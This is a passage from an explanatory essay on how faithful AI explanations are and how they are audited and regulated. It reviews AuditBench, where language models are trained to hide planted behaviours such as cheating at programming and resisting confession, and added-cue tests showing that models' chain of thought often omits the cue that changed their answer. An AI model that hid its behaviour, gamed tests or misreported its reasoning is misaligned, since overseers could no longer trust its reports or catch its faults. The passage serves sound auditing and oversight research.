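| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering in a chat. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say, and in prefilling, the investigator chooses the opening words of its answer. All three can elicit what the model has learned to hide in normal answers. In the automated versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the three techniques gave success rates of 34.5 to 35.0 per cent, no better than chatting alone.

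Tools that use the model's internals did less well. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, which counts against the claim that they are good for discovering unknowns, at least when this agent uses them.

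SAE features did help with one model, which had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation. When the agent could only chat with the model, it identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. When it also had SAE features about regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8 of 16. However, this model was one of the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools, so the result may overstate how useful the SAE is. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with another tool, a language model trained to describe the model's internals in words.

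Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between how well a tool performs alone and how much it helps an investigator the tool-to-agent gap. They describe three ways it arises. First, the agent may not use the tool. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, the tool may distract the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these leads. Third, the agent may have the evidence but fail to draw the conclusion. For the model that cheats at programming, the SAE found a feature about the format of inputs and outputs in programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and puzzles.

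A developer who scored the SAE only by whether its features were relevant would have counted that last case as a success. Kares and colleagues found a similar gap between heat maps' scores and people's estimates, though in this case the investigator is a program. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. A human auditor might also notice what Claude Haiku 4.5 missed, but AuditBench does not test this.

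A more basic limitation for safety decisions is that the benchmark's success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a sound model. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the agent can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. Adebayo and colleagues included sound networks in their experiment, which is how they found that heat maps highlight a tag the network ignores.

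### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Researchers who plant a fault want to be sure that the model has it, so they make it strong. Adebayo and colleagues used only faulty networks in which the shortcut changed more than 85 per cent of eligible outputs. Casper and colleagues' pasted triggers worked at least 92 per cent of the time. A shortcut that a network picks up by accident might influence one film in 20, and only in combination with something else. Casper and colleagues warn that finding planted triggers may be much easier than real debugging.

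Planting a fault can also leave traces that a natural fault would not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who found that training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small part of its internal activity in an easily interpreted way. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely. In AuditBench, the method of planting made a large difference. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type, if either, resembles a model with natural faults.

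Planted faults may also differ in kind from natural ones. Someone has to think of a fault before planting it, and has to describe it so that others can check the answer. This is possible for faults like "flatters the user" or "reacts to a fork", but not for a network's response to a faint texture that nobody has a word for. Such a fault could not be listed as one of eight options in a survey.

Success on planted faults does not put an upper limit on the number of natural faults an audit may have missed. Suppose researchers plant 20 faults in a model, and auditors find 18 of them as well as nine natural faults. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditors have found about 90 per cent of the natural faults, and about one remains. If auditors find only 30 per cent of natural faults, there were 30, and 21 remain. The audit results would be the same in both cases. Planting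 200 faults would make the success rate for planted faults more precise but would provide no more information about natural ones. Statistical bounds for a fair sample of cases don't help, because planted faults are not a sample of the natural ones.

This objection is correct, but it applies only when a method passes the test. If a method can't expose a strong, visible fault even when its users know where to look, it is unlikely to expose a weak one that nobody suspects. Gupta and colleagues, who describe their work on small networks as a worst-case analysis, similarly argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in those networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

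Failing an easy test is stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound method finds an easy planted fault 95 per cent of the time and a poor method finds it 30 per cent of the time. Finding the fault would then multiply the odds that the method is sound by about three, while missing it would divide them by 14.

Gupta and colleagues overstate the point, however, because an artificial model can be difficult for reasons that don't apply to ordinary models. They noticed that their training procedure had produced networks with very small gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part. This could explain why two methods that rely on gradients did badly. One of them, edge attribution patching, scored far better than random selection on most of the ordinary language models in MIB. In the invented calculation, if such peculiarities made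 a sound method fail 30 per cent of the time instead of 5, a failure would only roughly halve the odds.

Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a method, since it has only 12 triggers and one form of question. But researchers can check whether the test is responsible for a failure by trying another method on the same model. When the SAE helped the agent detect scepticism about AI regulation in only half the runs, a different tool that also reads the model's internals succeeded in 14 out of 16. This shows that the evidence could be found, so the misses do count against the SAE tool or the agent's use of it.

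The maker of the X-ray software could run this kind of test by training one copy to rely on a hospital's tag and another to ignore it. If the heat maps look much the same for both copies, the maker should not offer them as a way to find shortcuts. If they differ clearly, the maps can reveal reliance on a visible mark in films that contain it. They might still miss a network's reliance on the film's exposure, which has no outline to highlight.

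## How can a language model's own account of its reasons be tested?

A language model that reads X-rays could describe a film's exposure, which a heat map can't outline. It might write, "The shoulder looks too dark, so the film is probably overexposed." This sentence gives the shoulder's role, which a doctor would have to guess from a heat map. But the sentence comes from the system it is supposed to explain, and it may read well whether or not it is true.

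SHAP and LIME are procedures separate from the model, and researchers can work out what their numbers mean from their formulas. A written reason is more of the model's own output. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it arguing for conclusions, so they can write a suitable reason for almost any answer. Good prose doesn't make the reason more informative. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), researchers had a language model rewrite feature attributions as fluent text and found that fluency did not necessarily help another language model predict the first one's answers.

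### Reasons before and after the answer

When a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation can't have contributed to the answer, though it may still describe the model's reasons correctly.

A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and each piece of text it generates depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the model might have given the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote, or something in the question might have influenced both the reasoning and the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

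Developers train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before a separate reply. The reply often includes a short justification, and a user may see only the reply.

### Adding a cue to the question

A tester can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, but can give the model a reason to choose a particular answer. In an added-cue test, the tester asks a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and asks the question again with a cue that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the answer the cue suggests, the tester checks whether its reasoning mentions the cue. The score excludes cases in which the model doesn't switch.

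Suppose a tester asks a model which of four drugs is safest for a patient with kidney disease, and the model answers B. The tester then adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. The model now answers D, and its chain of thought compares the drugs' side effects without mentioning the professor. A reader would conclude that the model chose D because of the side effects, although these were the same when it chose B.

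In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with introducing this approach. They found that cues changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. A 2025 Anthropic study tried six kinds of cue on two reasoning models. Young reports that when a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of cue. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning depended on the cue in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The figure was 82.6 per cent under a second procedure, which searched for keywords such as "professor" and passed texts without a match to a panel of three language models. The table shows six of the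 models.

| Model | Acknowledged the cue, judged by Sonnet | Acknowledged the cue, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Although both procedures scored the same answers, Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by Sonnet's judgement and first by the other procedure. One likely reason is that the keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning doesn't rely on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent is almost twice the 2025 figure for that model. Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition, and the provider may have updated the model. An acknowledgement rate therefore means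 little without the exact cues and scoring rule.

The rate also depends on the kind of cue. In Sonnet's classifications, models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the cues that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent of the professor's opinions, and 35.5 per cent of the cues that said the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The lower rates are more worrying for a hospital, because a referral note that names a suspected disease works much like the professor's opinion.

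Users who see only the reply learn even less. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress mention of the cue, but it may be missing because a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning.

### What an omission proves

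Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the added-cue test does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A model's calculation involves far more than a paragraph can describe, so every written account leaves something out.

To support this, they ran other tests on chains of thought that had failed the added-cue test. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many set-ups, and in 60 per cent in one set-up. In those cases the reasoning had contributed to the answer, even though it didn't mention the cue. A further analysis found that part of a cue's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, the professor's opinion might change which side effects the model writes about, and that text might then lead it to answer D.

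Zaman and Srivastava also had three small models answer each question 128 times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor was close to 90 per cent. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But an independent 13 per cent chance on each attempt would be enough to produce that result, and a doctor normally reads only one explanation. For the other two models, the figure stayed below 50 per cent. When the cue was a line of metadata or a mark beside an answer, extra attempts made little difference.

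An unmentioned cue proves only that the explanation left something out, since the rest of the reasoning may be accurate. But omitting the factor that changed the answer can do as much harm as a false statement. A doctor who read the explanation about kidney disease would check the side effects and have no reason to ask whether the professor was right.

A model can mention the cue and still explain its answers badly. The usual score covers only answers that the cue changed, so a model that attributed every answer to the professor would score 100 per cent. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also include answers that the cue did not affect. They calculate the shares of affected and unaffected answers that a reader of the reasoning correctly identifies, then take the square root of the product. The model that attributed every answer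 to the professor would then score √(1 × 0) = 0.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to explain its own behaviour. Before and after training, they asked it to explain its verdicts on personal disputes in which the user had stated an opinion. When the opinion had changed the verdict, the model gave the opinion as the reason 1 per cent of the time before training and 84 per cent afterwards. But after training, it also gave the opinion as the reason for 82 per cent of the verdicts that would have been the same without it.

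Even when a model correctly mentions the professor, its account may leave out other influences, such as the order of the options. The tester knows only about the influence they added.

### Predicting the answer to an altered question

Added-cue tests also become less informative if models stop following the cues, because the tester then has nothing to score. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and measures simulatability instead.

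The researchers have a model answer a question about one case and explain its answer. They then pick a similar case from the same data set, differing in at most two details. A reader, in this study another language model, sees both cases and the original model's answer to the first, and predicts the original model's answer to the second. The reader then predicts again after seeing the explanation. Finally, the researchers run the original model on the second case to check both predictions.

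For example, a model might decide that a 45-year-old man with chest pain does not have heart disease, and explain that he is young and has normal blood pressure. The altered case is a 65-year-old man who is otherwise identical. A reader who hasn't seen the explanation might expect the same answer, while a reader who has might expect it to change. If the model now reports heart disease, the explanation was useful. Suppose that over 100 such pairs, the reader makes 80 correct predictions without explanations and 86 with them. The explanations removed 6 of the 20 errors, so the normalised gain is 30 per cent.

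Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, using five language models as readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers on average, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. For the best models in each family, the normalised gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. However, the replacements kept about 90 per cent of the benefit, so most of what the readers learned was not specific to the model they were trying to predict.

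For 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. If it had followed the stated principle, it would have continued again, while a preference for saving the women would fit both answers. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

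People may gain less from such explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. As in the earlier experiments with persuasive explanations, people's reactions were a poor guide to whether the text had helped. In the same study, language models predicted the answers of GPT-4 and two other models about equally well from a chain of thought and from reasons given after the answer.

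### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit when they studied unexpected behaviour, mostly in response to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Five language models had to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. None predicted better with explanations from two untrained models than from the conversation alone.

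The strongest readers already predicted well without explanations, which left less room for improvement. But the kind of task probably matters more, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, a patient record contains about ten details, most of them medically relevant, so an ordinary medical argument is likely to include something the model used. In an open-ended conversation, the cause of the model's behavior may be a parameter's name or a stray phrase, which an ordinary argument would not include.

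The same difference explains how a model can do well on the prediction test and badly on the added-cue test. Its explanation may correctly include age and blood pressure as factors but omit the professor's opinion. A prediction test that varies only age and blood pressure won't reveal the omission. The equivalent for the X-ray software would be testing the explanation only on films without a chest drain.

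A model's answers also sometimes have odd causes that no tester planted. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt for a story about two shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first on the list, and its chain of thought included the claim that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

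Training can improve a model's results on one test much more than on another. Hase and Potts rewarded models for reasoning that let a reader predict their answers to altered questions. This raised the score on added cues by 35 points, but accuracy on more general altered questions rose by only 2 points. The improvement on cues in favor of an answer also didn't extend to cues against one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also warns that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not transfer to others.

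Like tests with planted faults, both tests therefore support conclusions only about the kinds of cues and alterations the testers tried. But a user who doubts a particular reason can often check it directly. If the stated reason for a diagnosis is the patient's age, a doctor can change the age and run the case again. Several runs are better than one, because a model's answer to the same question may vary.

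### Testing the next model

Developers replace language models often, and the newer model may explain itself better or worse. Among the models Young tested, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged cues more often than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so more often than the older QwQ-32B. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that an overseer reading it is less able to detect problems.

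Young found no strong relationship between the number of parameters a model uses and how often it acknowledged cues. A good result for one model is therefore not evidence about its successor, even one from the same company. If a supplier changes the language model inside a hospital's software, the supplier has to repeat the tests on the new model, using cues and altered cases from the hospital's own work.

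## Do laws and engineering standards say when an explanation is good enough?

A supplier that puts a new language model into a hospital's software should retest the software's explanations, but few rules specify what result they must achieve. A rule can require that an explanation exists, that it suits the person who receives it, that someone tests it, and that it reaches a stated minimum in the test. Current laws and standards mostly impose only the first two requirements.

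### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. The first is systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. This group would include the X-ray software. The Act calls the maker of a system the provider, and an organisation that uses it, such as the hospital, the deployer.

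In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must be correct and comprehensible to deployers and, "where applicable", describe what the system can do to help explain its output. A provider could meet these duties with heat maps, but the article does not require a particular kind of explanation or define how much transparency is sufficient.

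The same article is stricter about accuracy. The instructions must state the level of accuracy that deployers can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could change it. The provider must also have tested the system against that level. There is no matching duty for explanations. A provider would have to report that its software finds, say, 92 per cent of collapsed lungs, but not how often its heat map correctly shows which parts of the image the model used.

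Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system, as appropriate, to interpret its output correctly, override the output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not require anyone to measure whether doctors who know about this bias catch more of the software's mistakes.

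Article 14 does contain one numerical rule. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can check whether two people did so. However, the rule doesn't limit how often they can be wrong, and two officers who see the same misleading highlight may both accept a false match. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

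Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system. Anyone who believes the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. A borrower who was refused a loan could therefore use it, but a patient whose collapsed lung the X-ray software missed generally could not, because medical devices belong to the other group of high-risk systems.

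An explanation can be clear and meaningful to a borrower without being faithful to the model. Haufe and colleagues point out that different explanation methods often disagree about the same decision, so a company that must explain itself can choose the answer that suits it. If one method attributes a refusal to the applicant's debts and another to her postcode, the bank has an obvious reason to prefer the first explanation. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right to explanation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Researchers could at least test whether explanations meet that goal, by giving people explanations of decisions with known errors and counting how many people find the error.

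Most of these duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules would otherwise have applied to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. According to ai-act-law.eu's copy of Article 113, they will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The X-ray supplier therefore has almost two more years before Articles 13 and 14 apply to it.

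The postponement does not mention the chapter containing Article 86, so under the Act's general rule the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a borrower could successfully rely on the right before then.

The Act also leaves out several settings where explanations could affect safety. It excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover software that identifies targets for a strike. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, and Articles 13 and 14 do not govern whether a company may release a new language model. Aircraft come under aviation law, which the Omnibus also amended, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

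### Aviation and medical guidance

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, describes what users need in more detail than the AI Act does. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates the explanations that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operations from those for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. A company seeking approval should work out which outputs need an explanation, then present each explanation clearly, in suitable detail and at a useful time. A pilot with ten seconds to avoid another aircraft might need only its position and the recommended turn, while an investigator would want the sensor data behind the recommendation.

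These objectives would help a company design a better display, but they do not set a minimum accuracy for the explanations. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, the first step towards turning its guidance into rules.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published guiding principles on transparency in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts. The principles describe transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, its performance and, when available, its logic. Because they include logic only "when available", a maker could follow them without explaining how its model reaches a finding. The principles are not binding, and they focus on whether information reaches the right people in a form they can use.

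### Voluntary standards

In 2021, NIST, the US government's measurement institute, published four principles that separate the demands on explainable AI unusually clearly. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Its intended users should be able to understand the explanations. The explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in the output is high enough.

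The third principle comes close to requiring faithfulness, which the articles of the AI Act do not require. A smooth but false account of a loan refusal could satisfy the first two principles and fail the third. But the principles do not include a score for deciding whether an explanation is faithful enough or a system is confident enough. NIST describes them as a roadmap for future measurement and evaluation, so they are not yet a finished test.

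The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. It defines explainability as a property that enables a given audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers the aims of users, developers, auditors, regulators and people affected by decisions, includes a section on evaluating explanations, and lists methods that organisations can use to comply with regulations. However, its stated scope is to describe approaches and advise on where they apply. Choosing a heat-map method from the list does not show that the maps are correct for a supplier's own network.

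Whether an explanation is good enough also depends on what counts as an explanation. A March 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), which the committee could still change, accepted any understandable statement of a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification is enough to support the decision, whether or not the system used it. So if a network detected a collapsed lung by reacting to a chest drain, a sentence about the dark rim of air beside the lung would still qualify. Freiesleben and König use the word "explanation" only for the actual reasons behind a decision.

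The draft included ideas that a tester could use. It defined behavioural accuracy as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's real decisions. A tester could measure this with altered cases, as Mayne and colleagues did. The draft's annex on limitations also covered confirmation bias and explanations that are too persuasive. But the definition of behavioural accuracy sets no minimum, so a supplier that measured 80 per cent would not know from it whether that was acceptable.

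Germany's standards institute, DIN, has a pre-standard on explainability, DIN SPEC 92001-3. Haufe and colleagues cite it to support their view that developers should start from users' requirements rather than from an algorithm. But they also count it among several frameworks that remain "relatively abstract" and lack concrete rules for particular uses. The others include guidelines from the World Health Organization and the UN's telecommunications agency, and Z-Inspection, a process for assessing whether AI is trustworthy.

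Haufe and colleagues also object that, because auditors and engineers ask different questions about the same model, a rule requiring only "an explanation" does not specify what would make it correct. They would translate each question into a formal requirement. Nobody can prove mathematically that the translation matches what the user meant, so they want users and specialists from several fields to agree on it first.

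### What a number would add

Aviation rules also contain vague phrases. Under the EU rules for large passenger aircraft, a failure that would be catastrophic must be "extremely improbable". But EASA's accompanying guidance defines this as an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. This tells engineers which event to count, over what period, and how rarely it may occur, whereas there is no comparable figure for "sufficiently transparent".

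| | Interpreting an AI system's output | AI system's accuracy | Catastrophic aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 13 | EASA aircraft rules and guidance |
| What to measure | Not stated | Accuracy, with the metrics declared | Probability per flight hour |
| Must the maker report a test result? | No | Yes | It must show compliance |
| Required level | "Sufficiently transparent" | No figure in the article | About one in a billion or less |

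A numerical requirement can still be hard to check. For example, testing alone cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour. For the most critical aircraft software, the usual standard therefore requires developers to do specific work, including tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. An assessor can check whether those tests are complete without knowing the software's exact failure rate. A requirement for explanations could similarly set a minimum programme of tests instead of a maximum failure rate.

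Lawmakers had a reasonable excuse for leaving numerical thresholds out of the AI Act, because the same articles apply to software that scores job applicants and software that looks for collapsed lungs, and no single threshold would suit both. Thresholds belong in standards for particular uses. A standard for the X-ray software might require that radiologists who see the heat map overrule at least 95 in 100 of the software's wrong findings (an invented figure), in tests on X-rays from hospitals that did not help develop the system. An assessor could check whether a supplier had met that requirement.

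Regulators cannot simply take a figure for when an explanation is good enough from existing research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reviewed studies of explainability in recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, for example. The studies evaluated explainability in five ways: case studies, comparisons, adjustments to the system's settings, surveys, and evaluations in operation. Most studies combined several of these, but they tested correctness far more often than effectiveness.

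CSET uses "correctness" to mean that a system matches its designers' specification, and "effectiveness" to mean that it works as intended in the real world. If a supplier specifies that its heat map must appear within two seconds and cover no more than a tenth of the film, a map that does both is correct, even if it highlights the wrong thing. Haufe and colleagues use "correctness" to mean that an explanation answers the user's question. If a regulator accepted a study of correctness in CSET's sense as evidence of correctness in Haufe's sense, it would approve maps that nobody had checked against the model.

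The review covered only recommendation systems, and CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"* says more work is needed to learn whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Other reviews have also found few tests with users. CSET recommends that governments invest in standards for evaluating AI and in people who can judge whether an evaluation suits its setting. Such people matter because a standard that mentions both deletion scores and diagnostic trials would not help a hospital inspector who can't tell them apart.

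### Should high-stakes models be simple enough to read?

Better rules for explanations would be a mistake if safety should rest on something else. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…* that designers should use models people can read directly. A separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could be used in its place. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, a user doesn't know whether her case is among the other 10 per cent.

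Rudin's example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On data from one Florida county, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula. A defendant could check every step and notice, for instance, that the court had counted someone else's offence as his.

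Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would forbid an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. The milder one would require companies that introduce an unreadable model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Either law would give an assessor something definite to compare, which the phrase "sufficiently transparent" does not. The milder law would also stop a company from claiming that only a complicated model could do the job when it had never tried a simple one.

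Readable models work best when the inputs already have meanings, such as age or number of offences. An X-ray is made of pixels, and a short list of rules about single pixels would be neither useful nor readable. Rudin points to image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of stored examples, but a radiologist may still not know which similarity led the network to match two dark patches. A readable model may also be less accurate. If it misses 80 of 1,000 collapsed lungs and an unreadable model misses 50, choosing it will leave more patients untreated unless its reasons help doctors catch at least 30 more misses than they would with the other model.

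Haufe and colleagues argue that people can misread even a weighted sum if it includes a suppressor variable. They report the same problem with generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input and are popular with people who want readable models. Suppose a hospital's risk formula adds points for high blood pressure and subtracts points for age, and the hospital prints the whole formula on a card. Every doctor could calculate the score, but some would still misread the role of age.

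Haufe and colleagues think that no model, however simple, has an unambiguous interpretation unless people know how its training data arose. They therefore reject the common idea that designers must trade accuracy for interpretability, though they accept that a model with few inputs leaves less to investigate. Rudin also disputes the trade-off, but on the grounds that readable models are often just as accurate.

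Their objection does not refute Rudin's proposal. The card shows exactly what the model computes, so nobody has to wonder whether a heat map represents it faithfully, and a statistician can explain why the formula subtracts points for age. A readable model would show the pneumonia rule about asthma, but a doctor would still need to know how hospitals had treated asthmatic patients to see the danger. A readable model is the better choice when it performs as well as an unreadable one and its users learn what the weights do and do not mean.

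### Is good performance enough?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues, by contrast, that regulators should care more about whether tests have confirmed a system's accuracy and reliability for a specific task than about whether someone can explain it. He points out that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still use lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism remains uncertain, because they had good evidence that these drugs helped.

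In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion about decisions for individual patients. A heat map shows a doctor which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but she has to guess what the model detected there and may assume it was what she would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation, including tests on data from sites other than the one where the model was developed. They still consider explanations useful for fixing faults and auditing a system as a whole.

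So far, the user studies support this view. A hospital with a limited budget would probably prevent more harm by testing the software on films from its own scanners than by buying a more attractive map.

But the comparison with medicines has limits. Aspirin has the same chemistry in every hospital, while an X-ray model may be used with a different scanner or changed by a software update, and its good results then no longer describe the system in use. A model can also be dangerous despite good results. The asthma rule predicted deaths correctly in the hospitals' own records. A trial in which doctors acted on the model might have revealed the danger, but only by withholding treatment from some of the patients who needed it. Anyone who had read the rule could have questioned it before the trial began.

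Supporters of validation can answer that the hospital should repeat the tests after every update and then monitor results. That would catch common faults, but not those too rare to appear in a practical number of tests. It also does little to help someone challenge a single decision. Knowing that a bank's model is 94 per cent accurate doesn't help a borrower who suspects that it used another customer's data. She needs to know which facts it used. Requiring the bank to disclose them would often help her more than an unverified account of how the model weighed them.

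### Do assessors need to see inside?

Those who want assessors to inspect a model's internal workings argue that tests can miss faults. For example, Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier to report a bullfrog whenever a smiling emoji appeared. A test on thousands of ordinary photographs would not reveal this fault, because none of them would contain the emoji. An assessor who could read the network's internal rule would find the fault without having to guess the trigger. The argument is stronger for a powerful language model, because no test could cover all its possible inputs and it might behave well only when being tested.

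But current tools seldom give such a clear view. Neither heat maps nor tools that read a model's internal activity were reliable in the tests with planted faults. If a law required assessors to examine internal features today, a company might pass because the tool missed a fault, and the public might mistake the inspection for proof of safety.

Legal access to a model is easier to justify than a duty to explain every output. An assessor with access can run tests the provider did not choose, compare several tools, and try better ones when they appear. Access also creates risks for trade secrets, patients' records and, with powerful models, security, so the law would have to restrict who gets it and how. If an assessor finds no fault, that result should count for little until the same tool has found known faults in similar models.

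None of these positions removes the need to measure performance. The stricter law Rudin proposes depends on a fair comparison of accuracy, and an assessor who finds a suspicious feature still has to show that it changes the model's behaviour. Validation should therefore come first for any safety-critical system, and readable models should replace unreadable ones that do no better. A further duty to explain makes sense when someone has to act on the reasons, such as a borrower correcting a record or a doctor deciding whether a model's finding depends on a chest drain. A modest amendment to Article 13 would help in those cases by requiring providers to state how they tested their explanations and what they found, as they already must for accuracy.

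## What would a benchmark for safety-critical use have to contain?

If the law required suppliers to report how they test their explanations, a supplier could still choose an easy test. A benchmark for safety-critical use would therefore have to specify the test before anyone sees the results. It would need ten elements, each addressing a failure found in earlier experiments.

### From a hazard to a claim

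The benchmark has to name a user and a hazard. In at least one study, AI explanations helped the most experienced participants but made the least experienced perform worse, so a single result for "clinicians" could hide worse performance among the junior doctors who work at night. "Misdiagnosis" is too broad a hazard because it covers both an unnecessary scan and a fatal delay. A hazard specific enough to test would be a junior doctor sending home a patient whose collapsed lung the software missed.

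Researchers can then write down the decision problem and tell participants the scoring rule they will use in the analysis. In most of the studies that Hullman, Kale and Hartline examined, researchers rewarded participants by a different rule.

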